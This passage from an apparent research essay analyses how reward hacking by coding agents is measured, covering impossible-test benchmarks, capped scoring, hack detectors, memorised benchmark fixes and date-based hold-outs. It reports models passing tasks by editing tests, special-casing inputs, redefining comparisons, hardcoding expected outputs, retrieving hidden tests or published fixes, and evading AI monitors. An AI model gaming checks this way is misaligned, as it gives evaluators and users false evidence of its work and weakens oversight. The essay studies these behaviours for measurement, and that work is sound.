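Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of each task in two ways. In the "one-off" version, it changed the expected result of a single test, so that, for example, a function that should return 2 has to return 3. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the correct test and added another that demands a different result for the same input. No program that follows the task description can pass either version. They therefore count every pass as a hack, and the pass rate is the hacking rate.

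An altered test might still accept correct work. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked for this by running the real fix and an empty change against each altered version, and dropped the version if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The final set has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench problems did not get this check because they come without standard solutions.

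Models can normally read the tests, and on SWE-bench they can also edit them. They can submit several times and see which tests failed. The instructions forbid changing the tests, and the strictest version also requires them to stop and explain if they find a flawed test.

The models date from 2025, so their rates are history by now. But the spread within one model, OpenAI's GPT-5, is still instructive:

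| Tasks | Condition | GPT-5's hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions and an option to hand the task back | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |
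| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Loose instructions | 92% |

The honest solve rate is zero in every row, so the ceiling effect can't explain any of these differences. Most of the gap between 1% and 92% comes from a few sentences of instructions, which made no significant difference to scores on the original LiveCodeBench problems. This supports METR's view that the wording of a task can shift the cheating rate. Because q0 depends on the setup as well as the model, a reported q0 is incomplete without the prompt.

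Other models responded less to the same changes. OpenAI's o3 still hacked 33% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems under the strictest instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 hacked 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks under strict instructions and 55% under looser ones.

Allowing several submissions raised the average hacking rate on those SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to cheat after an honest attempt fails, as the last-resort account predicts. The increase is small, but a model that can run the tests can find out that its honest attempt fails before submitting anything.

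### What the pass rate leaves out

ImpossibleBench uses the pass rate as its hacking rate, so failed hacks don't count. The rate therefore depends on both the model's tendency to hack and its skill at getting past all of a task's tests.

This may help explain two findings. Stronger models generally hacked more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 hacked less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models also hacked more often when the original SWE-bench task was easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a difficult task a model may need more time to understand the code, even just to cheat.

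Every task in the second finding's comparison was impossible, so the finding is not evidence against the ceiling argument. It shows how successful hacking varies with the difficulty of the surrounding work when the honest solve rate is fixed at zero. It also undermines the assumption that q0 is the same on every task. A rate measured on impossible versions of easy tasks could overstate how often the model would successfully hack a task that is hard to begin with.

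Impossible tasks are also useful for testing cheating detectors, because any run that passes is a known hack. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude models as monitors to check passing runs for cheating, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of the hacks on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one run they missed, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following a wrong test by citing compatibility with older software.

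### The faulty-test objection

The tests in ImpossibleBench are faulty, and an engineer who finds a faulty test should often correct it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a check that had been inverted for the benchmark. It changed the check back and left a comment explaining why. It is fair to criticize the model for breaking an explicit instruction, but the change probably improved the test.

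This is still cheating by NIST's standard, because the evaluator did not mean to allow it. But in another run, GPT-5 passed two contradictory checks by making one value count as equal to any text, which nobody could mistake for a repair. Someone who wants to predict behavior in real work would want to separate the two cases.

The objection is stronger for Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, which did at least 79% of their hacking on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks by editing tests. Some of those edits may have been well-meant corrections. GPT-5 and o3 used test editing and three other methods, each in more than 14% of their hacks. In more than two fifths of their hacks, then, they special-cased the tests, redefined comparisons, or counted calls so that the same input would return a different output the second time.

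One-off changes raise a further doubt. When the only test of some behavior contradicts the description, a model might reasonably guess that the test is the more exact statement of what the user wants. A conflicting pair is harder to misread, and GPT-5 did hack less on those tasks. (The ambiguous problems in EvilGenie, which come up later, raise a similar question.)

The main experiment also gave models no good way to quit. The instructions told them to stop if they found a flawed test, but the harness kept returning failed submissions for a fixed number of turns. When the researchers let models end the run by asking for a human, o3's hacking rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 49% to 12%, a drop almost as large as GPT-5's. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, perhaps because the model treated its change to the test as a fix and so had nothing to report.

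### From impossible tasks to hard ones

A second objection is that a model that behaves honestly on impossible tasks may not do so on tasks that are hard but solvable. On an impossible task, the honest course is to give up and report the contradiction. On a hard one, it is usually to keep working without knowing whether the work will succeed.

The best argument for impossible tasks is that every run helps to directly estimate q0, the rate at which a model cheats when it can't solve a task honestly. With 349 tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate of 54% has a standard error of less than three percentage points. On a benchmark that a model solves 95% of the time, it would take about 7,000 runs to get 349 in which the model is stuck.

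This reply seems right, but the precision applies only to q0 on tasks with contradictory tests. An evaluator could check how well q0 carries over by giving the same model hard, sound tasks with the same shortcuts, and using sealed runs to estimate how often the model gets stuck. Until someone does that, impossible tasks are better for comparing models or prompts than for predicting the rate of reward hacking in real use.

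Anthropic runs a similar test on its own models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems with no special prompt and 20.0% with a prompt against hacking. The older Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. These rates can't be compared with those from ImpossibleBench because the problems and prompts differ.

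All four figures are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 runs per condition. If there were 40 runs, the difference between 37.5% and 45.0% could easily be chance. On impossible tasks that involved using a graphical interface, the prompt cut Mythos Preview's hacking rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 hacked more with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). So a prompt that discourages hacking in one model may not discourage it in another.

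### Scores that can always go higher

Some tasks, such as speeding up a program, have no obvious maximum score. A shortcut can then raise the score even when honest work has gone well, as in BAITBENCH, so the limit of 1 − s on the hacking rate no longer applies.

The GSO benchmark (Shetty and Jain, 2025) tests how well models can speed up real codebases. To meet its demanding pass mark, a program must stay correct and reach at least 95% of a human expert's speedup.

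Shetty and Jain's HackDetector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's change, the model's change and a written rubric. It asks GPT-5 several times whether the model's change is a hack and takes the majority verdict. Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of flagged hacks by hand. The detector checks for tampering with the evaluation, and also for changes that work only on the kinds of input the tests use or that gain speed by removing features.

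On average, 30% of a model's attempts were hacks. Counting only hacks that passed the correctness tests lowers the average to 18%, though o3 reached 30% even on this narrower count. Counting only those that also met the full 95% speed requirement leaves 1% to 5%. All three averages are taken over every attempted task, so the entire drop from 30% comes from ignoring hacks that didn't earn the required score. Crude tricks rarely deliver an expert's speedup, so a stricter pass mark can lower the published hacking rate without making any model more honest.

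Shetty and Jain argue that evaluations like ImpossibleBench test whether models can exploit bad specifications, and that realistic, challenging problems are enough to bring out hacking. The 30% supports the second point, but we can't divide it into q0 and q1 without sealed runs.

The 30% and the much lower rates that Hamin and Edelman found on SWE-bench Verified come from different models and different definitions of hacking, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole difference to difficulty. On GSO, removing a feature to save time counts as a hack, while on SWE-bench it would more likely look like an ordinary bug.

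### Visible scoring as a rival explanation

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* recounts that METR reported unusually high hacking rates on RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks. Zhong and colleagues mention, for example, that o3 tampered with the function that measured time. Such rates may be high because the tasks are difficult, or because a model that can see how the scoring works can identify exactly what to attack.

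ImpossibleBench directly measures how seeing the tests affects hacking, because the honest solve rate stays at zero when they are hidden. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests on SWE-bench, successful hacking fell almost to nothing. Most of the few remaining passes came from code that tried to handle a range of unexpected tests. Test visibility alone can therefore change the hacking rate as much as any difference between an easy benchmark and a hard one.

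The reason for the drop is less clear. When tests are hidden, the model has no tests to target, but it also gets no sign that its work has failed, so it may have no reason to cheat. Read-only tests are more useful here because the model can still see that its work is failing. They stopped Claude Opus 4.1 from editing the tests, its usual method, but not from special-casing or redefining comparisons.

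Pressure from a user can add to the effect of a visible score. In *Chasing the Public Score*, a simulated user keeps asking a coding agent to raise its score on a file that contains the correct labels. In a preliminary task of classifying table rows, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the labels within ten rounds. The agents may have had good honest solutions by then, but there was no score at which the user would stop asking.

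To isolate the effect of difficulty, an evaluator should make the scoring equally visible on the easy and hard tasks and use the same pass mark for both.

### Capping the honest score

*Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?* proposes CapCode, a method for building coding tasks on which honest work can do well but cannot get full marks. The tests contain a random element that caps the score honest work can reach, so a score well above the cap is evidence of cheating.

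Suppose a task has 100 tests. The task description determines the correct answer for 80 of them, while each of the other 20 accepts one of two possible answers, chosen by a separate coin flip. A perfect honest program passes the 80 and, on average, half of the other 20, for an expected score of 90. It would score 97 or more only about once in 780 attempts. A model that reads the expected answers or alters the tests can score 100.

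The average score would give a rough hacking rate without anyone reading transcripts. If hacked runs score 100 and honest runs average 90, the most that honest work can score, an overall average of 93 means that 30% of runs were hacked. If honest runs average 85, the same overall average means that 53% were. Assuming that every honest run reaches the cap therefore underestimates the hacking rate for weaker models.

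Unlike ImpossibleBench, this design gives the model a real task that it can mostly do. Models that would otherwise be at the ceiling can still raise their scores by cheating. The paper reports that CapCode detects cheating while preserving the ranking of the models, and that CapReward, a training reward that discourages scores beyond the cap, reduces cheating.

In the hypothetical version, a cap would miss two kinds of hacking. A model that raises its score from 60 to 85 by cheating stays below the cap and looks honest. Copying a published fix would not help a model predict the coin flips, so a copied solution would score no better than a good honest one. A capped evaluation is well suited to catching models that exploit the tests, but it should be paired with a separate check for copied answers.

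### Broken tasks in saturated benchmarks

Evaluators also create impossible tasks by accident. As models improve, they solve the sound tasks in a benchmark, and broken tasks make up a growing share of the unsolved ones. A study of hacking on those unsolved tasks is therefore partly an uncontrolled version of ImpossibleBench.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. It found that 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable model or person. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct fix could lack. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the task description. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

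That makes about 82 broken tasks and 56 in which the reviewers found no serious flaw. If a stronger model solved half of the 56 and none of the 82, the broken share of its failures would rise from 59% to 75%. (The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 struggled with.)

Real models have scored well above what the sound tasks alone allow. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 tasks, so if the tests had not changed, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 broken ones. It could have passed some of those by correctly guessing what the tests required. OpenAI attributes some earlier passes of this kind to memorized fixes. Copying the published fix would also work, since the tests were written to accept it.

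These accidental impossible tasks are much worse for measuring q0 than deliberate ones, because SWE-bench hides its tests. A model can fix the described bug and finish without learning that the tests require a function it was never told about. Its honest solve rate on such a task is close to zero, but it sees no sign of failure, so the evaluator learns little about its restraint if it doesn't hack.

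Removing the broken tasks can restore the ceiling effect, as it did for Claude Opus 5 on Dan and colleagues' repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. To observe what such a model does when it is stuck, an evaluator needs new tasks that are hard and fair, or tasks deliberately broken in a way the model can detect.

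## How memorized solutions make tasks easier

If a model's training data included the fix that a project's programmers wrote, the model can pass the coding task by reproducing that fix from memory, without solving the task or hacking it. The task is then easier for this model than for an equally capable model that never saw the fix, so the first model gets stuck less often and has less reason to hack.

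### A drop in difficulty for one model

In IRT terms, memorization acts like a lower difficulty, b, for one model on one task, while b stays the same for everyone else.

Suppose a model's ability equals the difficulty of a task, so its honest solve rate, s, is 0.50. If a memorized solution lowers the difficulty by two units (logits), s rises to 0.88. With q0 at 0.3 and q1 at zero, the hacking rate falls from 15% to 3.6%. The model still hacks in 30% of the runs where it gets stuck, but it now gets stuck in 12% of runs instead of 50%.

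The drop of two units is only an illustration. It would be larger for a fix that the model can recite and smaller for one that it partly remembers.

In this example, a second model with the same ability and q0 would look much less prone to hacking if its training data included the benchmark's fixes. Measuring its q0 to the same precision would also take nearly five times as many runs.

A standard IRT analysis gives each task a single difficulty for all models, so it would attribute the second model's extra passes to higher ability rather than memorization. If the model had memorized every task equally well, an evaluator could not detect this from those results alone, because lowering the difficulty of every task has the same effect as raising the model's ability. An evaluator therefore needs some tasks that the model cannot have seen.

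### Leaked questions in human exams

Exam administrators have long faced this problem. Computer-based exams often reuse questions for months, and early candidates can pass them on to later candidates. Psychometricians call the resulting advantage item preknowledge.

Shu (2010), in *Detecting Test Cheating Using a Deterministic, Gated Item Response Theory Model*, proposed an IRT model for it, which later appeared in a journal as Shu, Henson and Luecht (2013), *Using Deterministic, Gated Item Response Theory Model to Detect Test Cheating*. The model gives each candidate two abilities. One, θt, is the candidate's true ability, and the other, θc, is the ability the candidate shows on leaked questions. Two switches determine which ability applies:

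- I is 1 if the question has leaked and 0 if it has not.
- T is 1 if the candidate benefits from leaks and 0 if not.

The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is θc if both switches are 1, and θt otherwise. A candidate with preknowledge therefore still has to rely on true ability for the fresh questions.

The difference θc − θt is the candidate's gain from the leak. Raising ability by two units on the leaked questions has the same effect as lowering their difficulty by two units, so the gain in the coding example above is 2. A candidate with that gain might answer 50% of the fresh questions correctly and 88% of equally difficult leaked ones.

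The exam board has to supply I for each question. The method then estimates the question difficulties, each candidate's two abilities, and the probability that θc is higher than θt. For a candidate who gained nothing, this probability ends up near 0.5, because the method starts by treating either ability as equally likely to be higher. Only a value close to 1 is strong evidence of preknowledge.

Shu argues that a candidate who saw the leaked questions but gained nothing from them counts as honest, because the candidate's score is still accurate. The same reasoning applies to the ceiling effect, since a model is no less likely to get stuck if its memory doesn't help it pass.

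The method would be hard to apply to language models, mainly because evaluators rarely know what was in the training data and so can't supply I. *Advancing test security*, which proposes a later model in the same family, warns that most detection methods need to know which questions leaked and do much worse when that information is wrong or incomplete. The method also assumes one gain per candidate, while a language model may have memorized one fix word for word and another only roughly.

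The difficulty estimates can also be wrong. They depend on enough test takers not having seen the leaked questions, so a task that every model has memorized looks the same as an easy one.

### OpenAI's memorization probes

That last possibility is a concern for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI first noticed signs of memorization in its own models. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter's name and the approximate version of the software that introduced it.

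Thirty-one tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, but their effect on the hacking rate depends on how close the model is to the ceiling. A model that fails 100 of the 500 tasks would have about a third more failures without 31 such passes. A model that fails only 15 would instead fail 46, about three times as many, and with q0 at 0.3, its expected hacking rate would rise from 0.9% to 2.8%.

OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorization. For each task, another model, GPT-5, had up to 15 turns to draw out what the tested model remembered. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, tests and correct fix, and it could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new detail about the task each reply contained. When the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

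All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from code that the fix had removed.

The GPT-5.2 example is less clear-cut than it looks. The hint was that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and any competent programmer would then add a check for a missing username. But GPT-5.2 also added a check for a missing password, as the real fix did, even though the hint was only about the username.

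These probes show that models have memorized parts of the benchmark, but not how common this is, because OpenAI doesn't report the share of tasks with strong contamination. The probes could also overstate or understate how much a model's memory helps it in an ordinary run. A model that recites a fix after 15 turns of prompting might not recall it while working on the task. And a model that can't recite the fix may still know something useful. GPT-5.2, for example, knew the parameter name, apparently from the software's release notes.

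OpenAI also says that models that saw a problem in training are more likely to solve it, but supports this with examples rather than a comparison of pass rates. When it ran the same probes on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

### Naming the faulty file

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, used simpler probes that measure how often a model succeeds. In the first, a model gets a project's name and a bug description, but no code, and has to name a file that the real fix changed. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

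Some of this is ordinary knowledge or inference. About a quarter of the descriptions mention the file, and someone who knows a project well can often guess where a bug is. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on other sets of tasks, and also calculated each score without the descriptions that contain file paths or import statements. These are o3's results:

| Tasks | All descriptions | Without paths or imports |
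|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer bugs from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Bugs from seven other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

(The paper's text says that no model got more than 53% on the other projects, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude Opus 4.)

Liang and colleagues stress the drop between SWE-bench and other projects, which they attribute to models knowing the benchmark's 12 projects unusually well. But o3 already loses 17 of the 21 points on newer bugs from the same projects. This suggests that o3 remembers the benchmark's particular bugs, or the discussions around them, more than the projects in general.

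Part of the 17 points may come from clearer task descriptions, because human reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for clarity, which should make the file easier to guess. The other SWE-bench tasks didn't pass that review, and o3 still did 10 points better on them than on the newer bugs.

Finding the right file is only the first step in fixing a bug, and the difference between 59% and 76%, about 0.8 units on the IRT scale, applies only to that step. An agent that can search the code may find the file quickly anyway, so remembering it may save time without changing whether the agent passes.

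### Rewriting and completing the fix

The second probe by Liang and colleagues tests memory of the fix more directly. They deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked models to write them again, given the rest of the file and the bug description. They measured what share of five-token sequences (tokens are words or symbols) matched the corrected code. For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on the newer bugs.

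A corrected function usually keeps most of its old code, so a high overlap could mean that the model remembers only the buggy version. Liang and colleagues therefore also compared the output with the buggy code. On SWE-bench Verified, the output was generally slightly closer to the corrected code, while on the newer bugs it was closer to the buggy code for six of the eight models. A model that solves a bug without remembering the fix will also write something closer to the correction, but that should happen with the newer bugs too.

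In the third probe, models had to continue the code leading up to the changed lines, with no description of the bug. A task counted as memorized if the model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. The rate ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4. This is the most direct evidence of memory, because without a bug description the model has no problem to solve. But some changes are short enough to guess, and Liang and colleagues don't report how often models guessed correctly on newer code.

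None of these probes tests whether memory helps an agent pass, but a mathematics study comes closer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. On a newer benchmark, it completed none and answered 2% correctly. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, answered only 2.4% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly.

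Nobody can reliably answer a question with 40% of it missing, so the model's correct answers clearly depended on memory. But the model may have remembered only the questions and not the solutions. In the paper's example, it restores the missing text and then works through the solution. A similar coding experiment would need to compare complete runs on memorized and unfamiliar bugs of equal difficulty.

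### When memory leads to more hacking

A model that remembers only part of a solution may be more likely to hack. If it remembers that a bug has a published fix, but not what the fix was, it has a good reason to look for the fix.

This may explain Gui's run on the video decoder. The model recalled that a fix existed, then immediately tried to download the current code. When the download failed, it searched the local copy of the project for later changes, and only then worked out a fix from the code.

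Knowing how benchmarks work can have the same effect, even without any memory of the particular bug. In another run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a whole project and then rewind it to before the fix, so the fix might still be somewhere in the copy.

Clues in the environment can replace memory altogether. Jain explains how one of Cursor's agents noticed that the installed program was a newer version without the bug it was working on, and worked out that someone had already fixed it.

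A model could also remember what the tests expect and hardcode it. Jain reports a similar case in which an agent obtained the hidden test files during its run and hardcoded the error message they required. A model that had memorized the tests could do the same without looking anything up. Closing the shortcuts wouldn't stop this, and the transcript might show nothing suspicious except the hardcoded value.

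In the formula, a complete memory raises s, while a partial one may leave s unchanged and raise q0. Suppose a model starts with an honest solve rate of 0.5, a q0 of 0.3 and a q1 of zero on every task. It then memorizes the complete fix for 40% of the tasks, which lowers its hacking rate on them to 3.6%. On another 20%, it remembers only that a fix exists, and its q0 doubles to 0.6, which raises its hacking rate on them to 30%. The overall hacking rate is 13.4%, close to the original 15%, even though memory has changed the model's behavior on 60% of the tasks.

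### Whether recall counts as hacking

Gui's rule that recall is honest work is easy to defend. An engineer who remembers how a colleague fixed the same bug last year isn't cheating by fixing it the same way. The model also has no choice about remembering what it learned in training, as it does about searching for an answer.

The counterargument is that a recalled fix makes the score as misleading as a copied one does. Recalling a fix could also count as cheating by NIST's standard, since an evaluator who wants to measure debugging presumably doesn't want to reward memorization. Ludwig and colleagues' judges counted using a remembered fix as a shortcut attempt.

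Other definitions leave open whether recalling a memorized solution counts as reward hacking. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement. Recall does undermine the measurement, but their examples of solution contamination all involve a model looking something up during the run. Under the judging instructions in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), any answer retrieved from outside the environment counts as hacking. The judge is supposed to consider "what the agent obtained, not where it connected", but every channel in the instructions is some kind of search or download.

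It is probably best to count recalled fixes separately, as invalid passes. They are poor evidence that a model can debug unfamiliar code, so they shouldn't count toward its ability. They are also almost no evidence of whether the model would take a shortcut when stuck, so adding them to the hacking rate would make that rate harder to interpret.

Some cases will still be hard to classify as recall or hacking. When GPT-5.2 remembered the `edit_only` parameter, it reasoned that hidden tests would check the new behavior. If it added the parameter for that reason, it was using its memory to satisfy the tests rather than the request, which is close to hacking. Recall seems a fairer description if it just thought the feature should work as it does in the released software.

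The choice of rule can greatly change the published rate. Suppose the model from the first example does 1,000 runs, half of them on tasks whose fixes it has memorized. On the 500 unfamiliar runs, it solves 250, gets stuck in 250 and hacks in 75 of those. On the 500 memorized runs, it could have solved 250 without memorization, passes another 190 only because of it, gets stuck in 60 and hacks in 18 of those.

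| Treatment of recalled passes | Calculation | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as honest | 93 of 1,000 | 9.3% |
| Count them as hacks | 283 of 1,000 | 28.3% |
| Remove those runs | 93 of 810 | 11.5% |
| Remove all runs on memorized tasks | 75 of 500 | 15% |

Removing only the recalled passes doesn't restore the original 15%. The 250 memorized tasks that the model could have solved anyway stay in the denominator, while most of the runs in which it would have been stuck disappear. The evaluator has to remove every run on a memorized task, including the failed ones.

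In practice, an evaluator can't see which passes depended on memory. Flagging every pass on a memorized task would raise the count of recalled passes from 190 to 440 and change the second row to 53%. Gui doesn't report how many fixes the models recalled, so readers can't recalculate those results under a stricter rule.

Sealed runs don't remove the model's memory of solutions, so the honest solve rate they measure includes tasks the model solved by recall. That rate is right for estimating how often the model was stuck on those tasks, because a model that remembers the fix isn't stuck. But applying it to a company's private code, which the model has never seen, would underestimate how often the model will get stuck.

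## Testing on problems newer than the training data

A model can't have memorized a solution that nobody had published when its training data ended. Evaluators therefore often test a model only on problems that appeared after its training cutoff, which they call held out by date. A model that remembers the fix has no need to cheat, so using newer problems should give a hacking evaluation more runs in which cheating could show up.

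### How date-based hold-outs work

The best-known example in coding is *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), which collects problems from regular contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and labels each problem with its contest date. To test a new model, an evaluator keeps only the problems dated after the model's training cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff.

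Problem dates can also reveal memorization. One DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September 2023, the month Jain and colleagues give for the model's release. Another model, Codestral, fell from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones. A jump in difficulty probably does not explain the DeepSeek model's drop, because GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the LeetCode problems did not change drastically over the months, and its training data ended before the earliest of those problems. The drop was also mostly confined to LeetCode, and the model's scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable.

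*SWE-rebench* (2025) applies the idea to bugs in real projects. Its software continuously collects new bug reports and their fixes from GitHub. The team runs every model in the same harness with the same prompts, and marks results that include bugs reported before the model's release. According to *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026), the leaderboard had 860 Python tasks in June 2026, with new batches added monthly.

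Recent problems stop being held out when developers release models with later training cutoffs. The latest public release of LiveCodeBench in July 2026 was still v6, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, and the problems in v6 end in April 2025. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes testing on a recent part of the benchmark as common practice. But according to *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), GPT-5.5's training data runs to December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7's to January 2026, so no part of v6 is newer than either model's training data.

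### How far scores fall after the cutoff

In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 534 bugs that crashed the Linux kernel. They split the bugs at January 2025, the cutoff of both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An AI judge decided whether each successful fix had the same structure and logic as the developers' fix.

| Model | Result | Fixed before the cutoff | Fixed after the cutoff |
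|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Stopped the crash | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Matched the developers' fix | 16.7% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stopped the crash | 67.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Matched the developers' fix | 13.3% | 11.3% |

(These are averages over ten attempts per bug for Gemini and three for Claude.)

Matching the developers' fix is the better sign of memory, because there are many ways to stop a crash. Huang and colleagues report an advantage of up to 25% for older bugs on this measure. The 25% is a relative difference, since Gemini matched the fix at least once in ten attempts for 33.0% of older bugs and 26.3% of newer ones.

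They call the difference significant, but their percentages imply only 218 older bugs and 316 newer ones. On a single attempt, Gemini stopped 78.4% of the older crashes and 72.2% of the newer ones. The gap of about six points has a standard error of almost four points, so it could easily be due to chance.

If the drop is real, it changes the hacking rate proportionally more than the score. Over ten attempts, Gemini failed to stop the crash in 22% of runs on older bugs and 27% on newer ones. If q0 (the hacking rate when honest work fails) were the same for both groups and Gemini never hacked when honest work would have succeeded, its hacking rate would be more than a fifth higher on the newer bugs.

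New problems can still be too easy. Dan and colleagues report a top score of 98.0% on the 51 tasks in the hard part of SWE-Bench Pro V2. A model that did as well on new tasks would be stuck in only 2% of runs. Evaluators therefore have to keep making the tasks harder as well as newer.

### What spoils a before-and-after comparison

Models may do worse on newer problems because those problems are harder. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on puzzles written by people, and every model did worse on the newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier. Grok 4.7 had the largest drop, at 24 percentage points, but its stated cutoff of June 2026 covers the newest puzzles, so a lack of exposure to them is a poor explanation for its drop. The newest group has only 56 puzzles, so each drop has a standard error of about eight points.

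Models also tend to know less about recent material, even when it predates their training cutoff. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested knowledge of different versions of software libraries. On features that changed between versions, scores fell by 4.8 points across releases before a model's cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it, while scores on stable features stayed flat. *LibEvoBench* attributes the decline to programmers having written less code with the newer versions by the time of training. An agent could therefore get stuck on a recent bug because the code is unfamiliar, whether or not it would otherwise have remembered the fix.

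Zhang and Stadie asked five models to forecast events that were decided at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff, so no model could have memorized the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier events. An evaluator who relied on comparing scores for earlier and later events would have wrongly concluded that these four had memorized the answers.

How well a model memorizes a problem depends partly on how many copies of it are in the training data. Zhang and Stadie reanalyzed an experiment in which researchers inserted known numbers of copies of benchmark questions into a model's training data. One copy raised accuracy on those questions by about 1 point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40. A fix published a month before the cutoff may have few copies online, so a model may have barely memorized it even though it counts as old.

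The cutoffs are imprecise too. Developers usually give only a month, and Zhang and Stadie could date one Qwen3.5 model's cutoff only to the year 2026. Later training can also expose a model to problems newer than its original cutoff. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) assembled about 265,000 tasks for reinforcement learning, including all LiveCodeBench problems from before February 2025. They tested their own models on later problems, but someone who relied on the original cutoff of a model trained on this collection could count some of its training problems as unseen.

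For bugs in real projects, the evaluator has to choose which date to compare with the model's training cutoff. Huang and colleagues used the date of the fix. By that rule, a bug reported in December 2024 and fixed in March 2025 is new to a model with a January 2025 cutoff, even though the model may have been trained on the report and the early discussion.

A problem that is in no public benchmark may still be older than the training data, as Gui's video-decoder task showed. Testing only on newer problems also doesn't stop a model from looking up the answer during a run.

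### EvilGenie

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured reward hacking on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent had ten minutes, no web search and a folder containing the problem, a solution template, most of the tests and a script to run them. It could edit any file, so it could easily hardcode the expected answers or change the tests.

The researchers used three methods to find hacks. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flagged programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Software flagged any change to the test files, and AI judges read the submitted code. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

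The judges worked best. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed no known hack. The hidden tests were less reliable. Of the 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, only seven were hacks. Three were heuristic solutions, which have some sensible structure but don't solve the problem in general, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case.

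Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous, meaning that their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem description. The main results keep these separate:

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct, 145 unambiguous problems | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Hardcoded tests, 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
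| Heuristic solution, 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hardcoded tests, nine ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

The ceiling effect doesn't explain the low hardcoding rates on the unambiguous problems. Claude had no correct honest solution in 84 of its 145 runs, and it hardcoded tests in three of those 84. If it was stuck in all 84, its q0 is about 4%. Codex hardcoded tests in one of 33 such runs, or 3%. With so few runs, its true rate could be as high as 16%.

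Claude's q0 depends heavily on the definition of hacking. Some heuristic solutions calculated the answer for small inputs and returned a fixed value for large ones. Gabor and colleagues class these as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking. Counting them as hacking would raise Claude's q0 from 4% to 39%.

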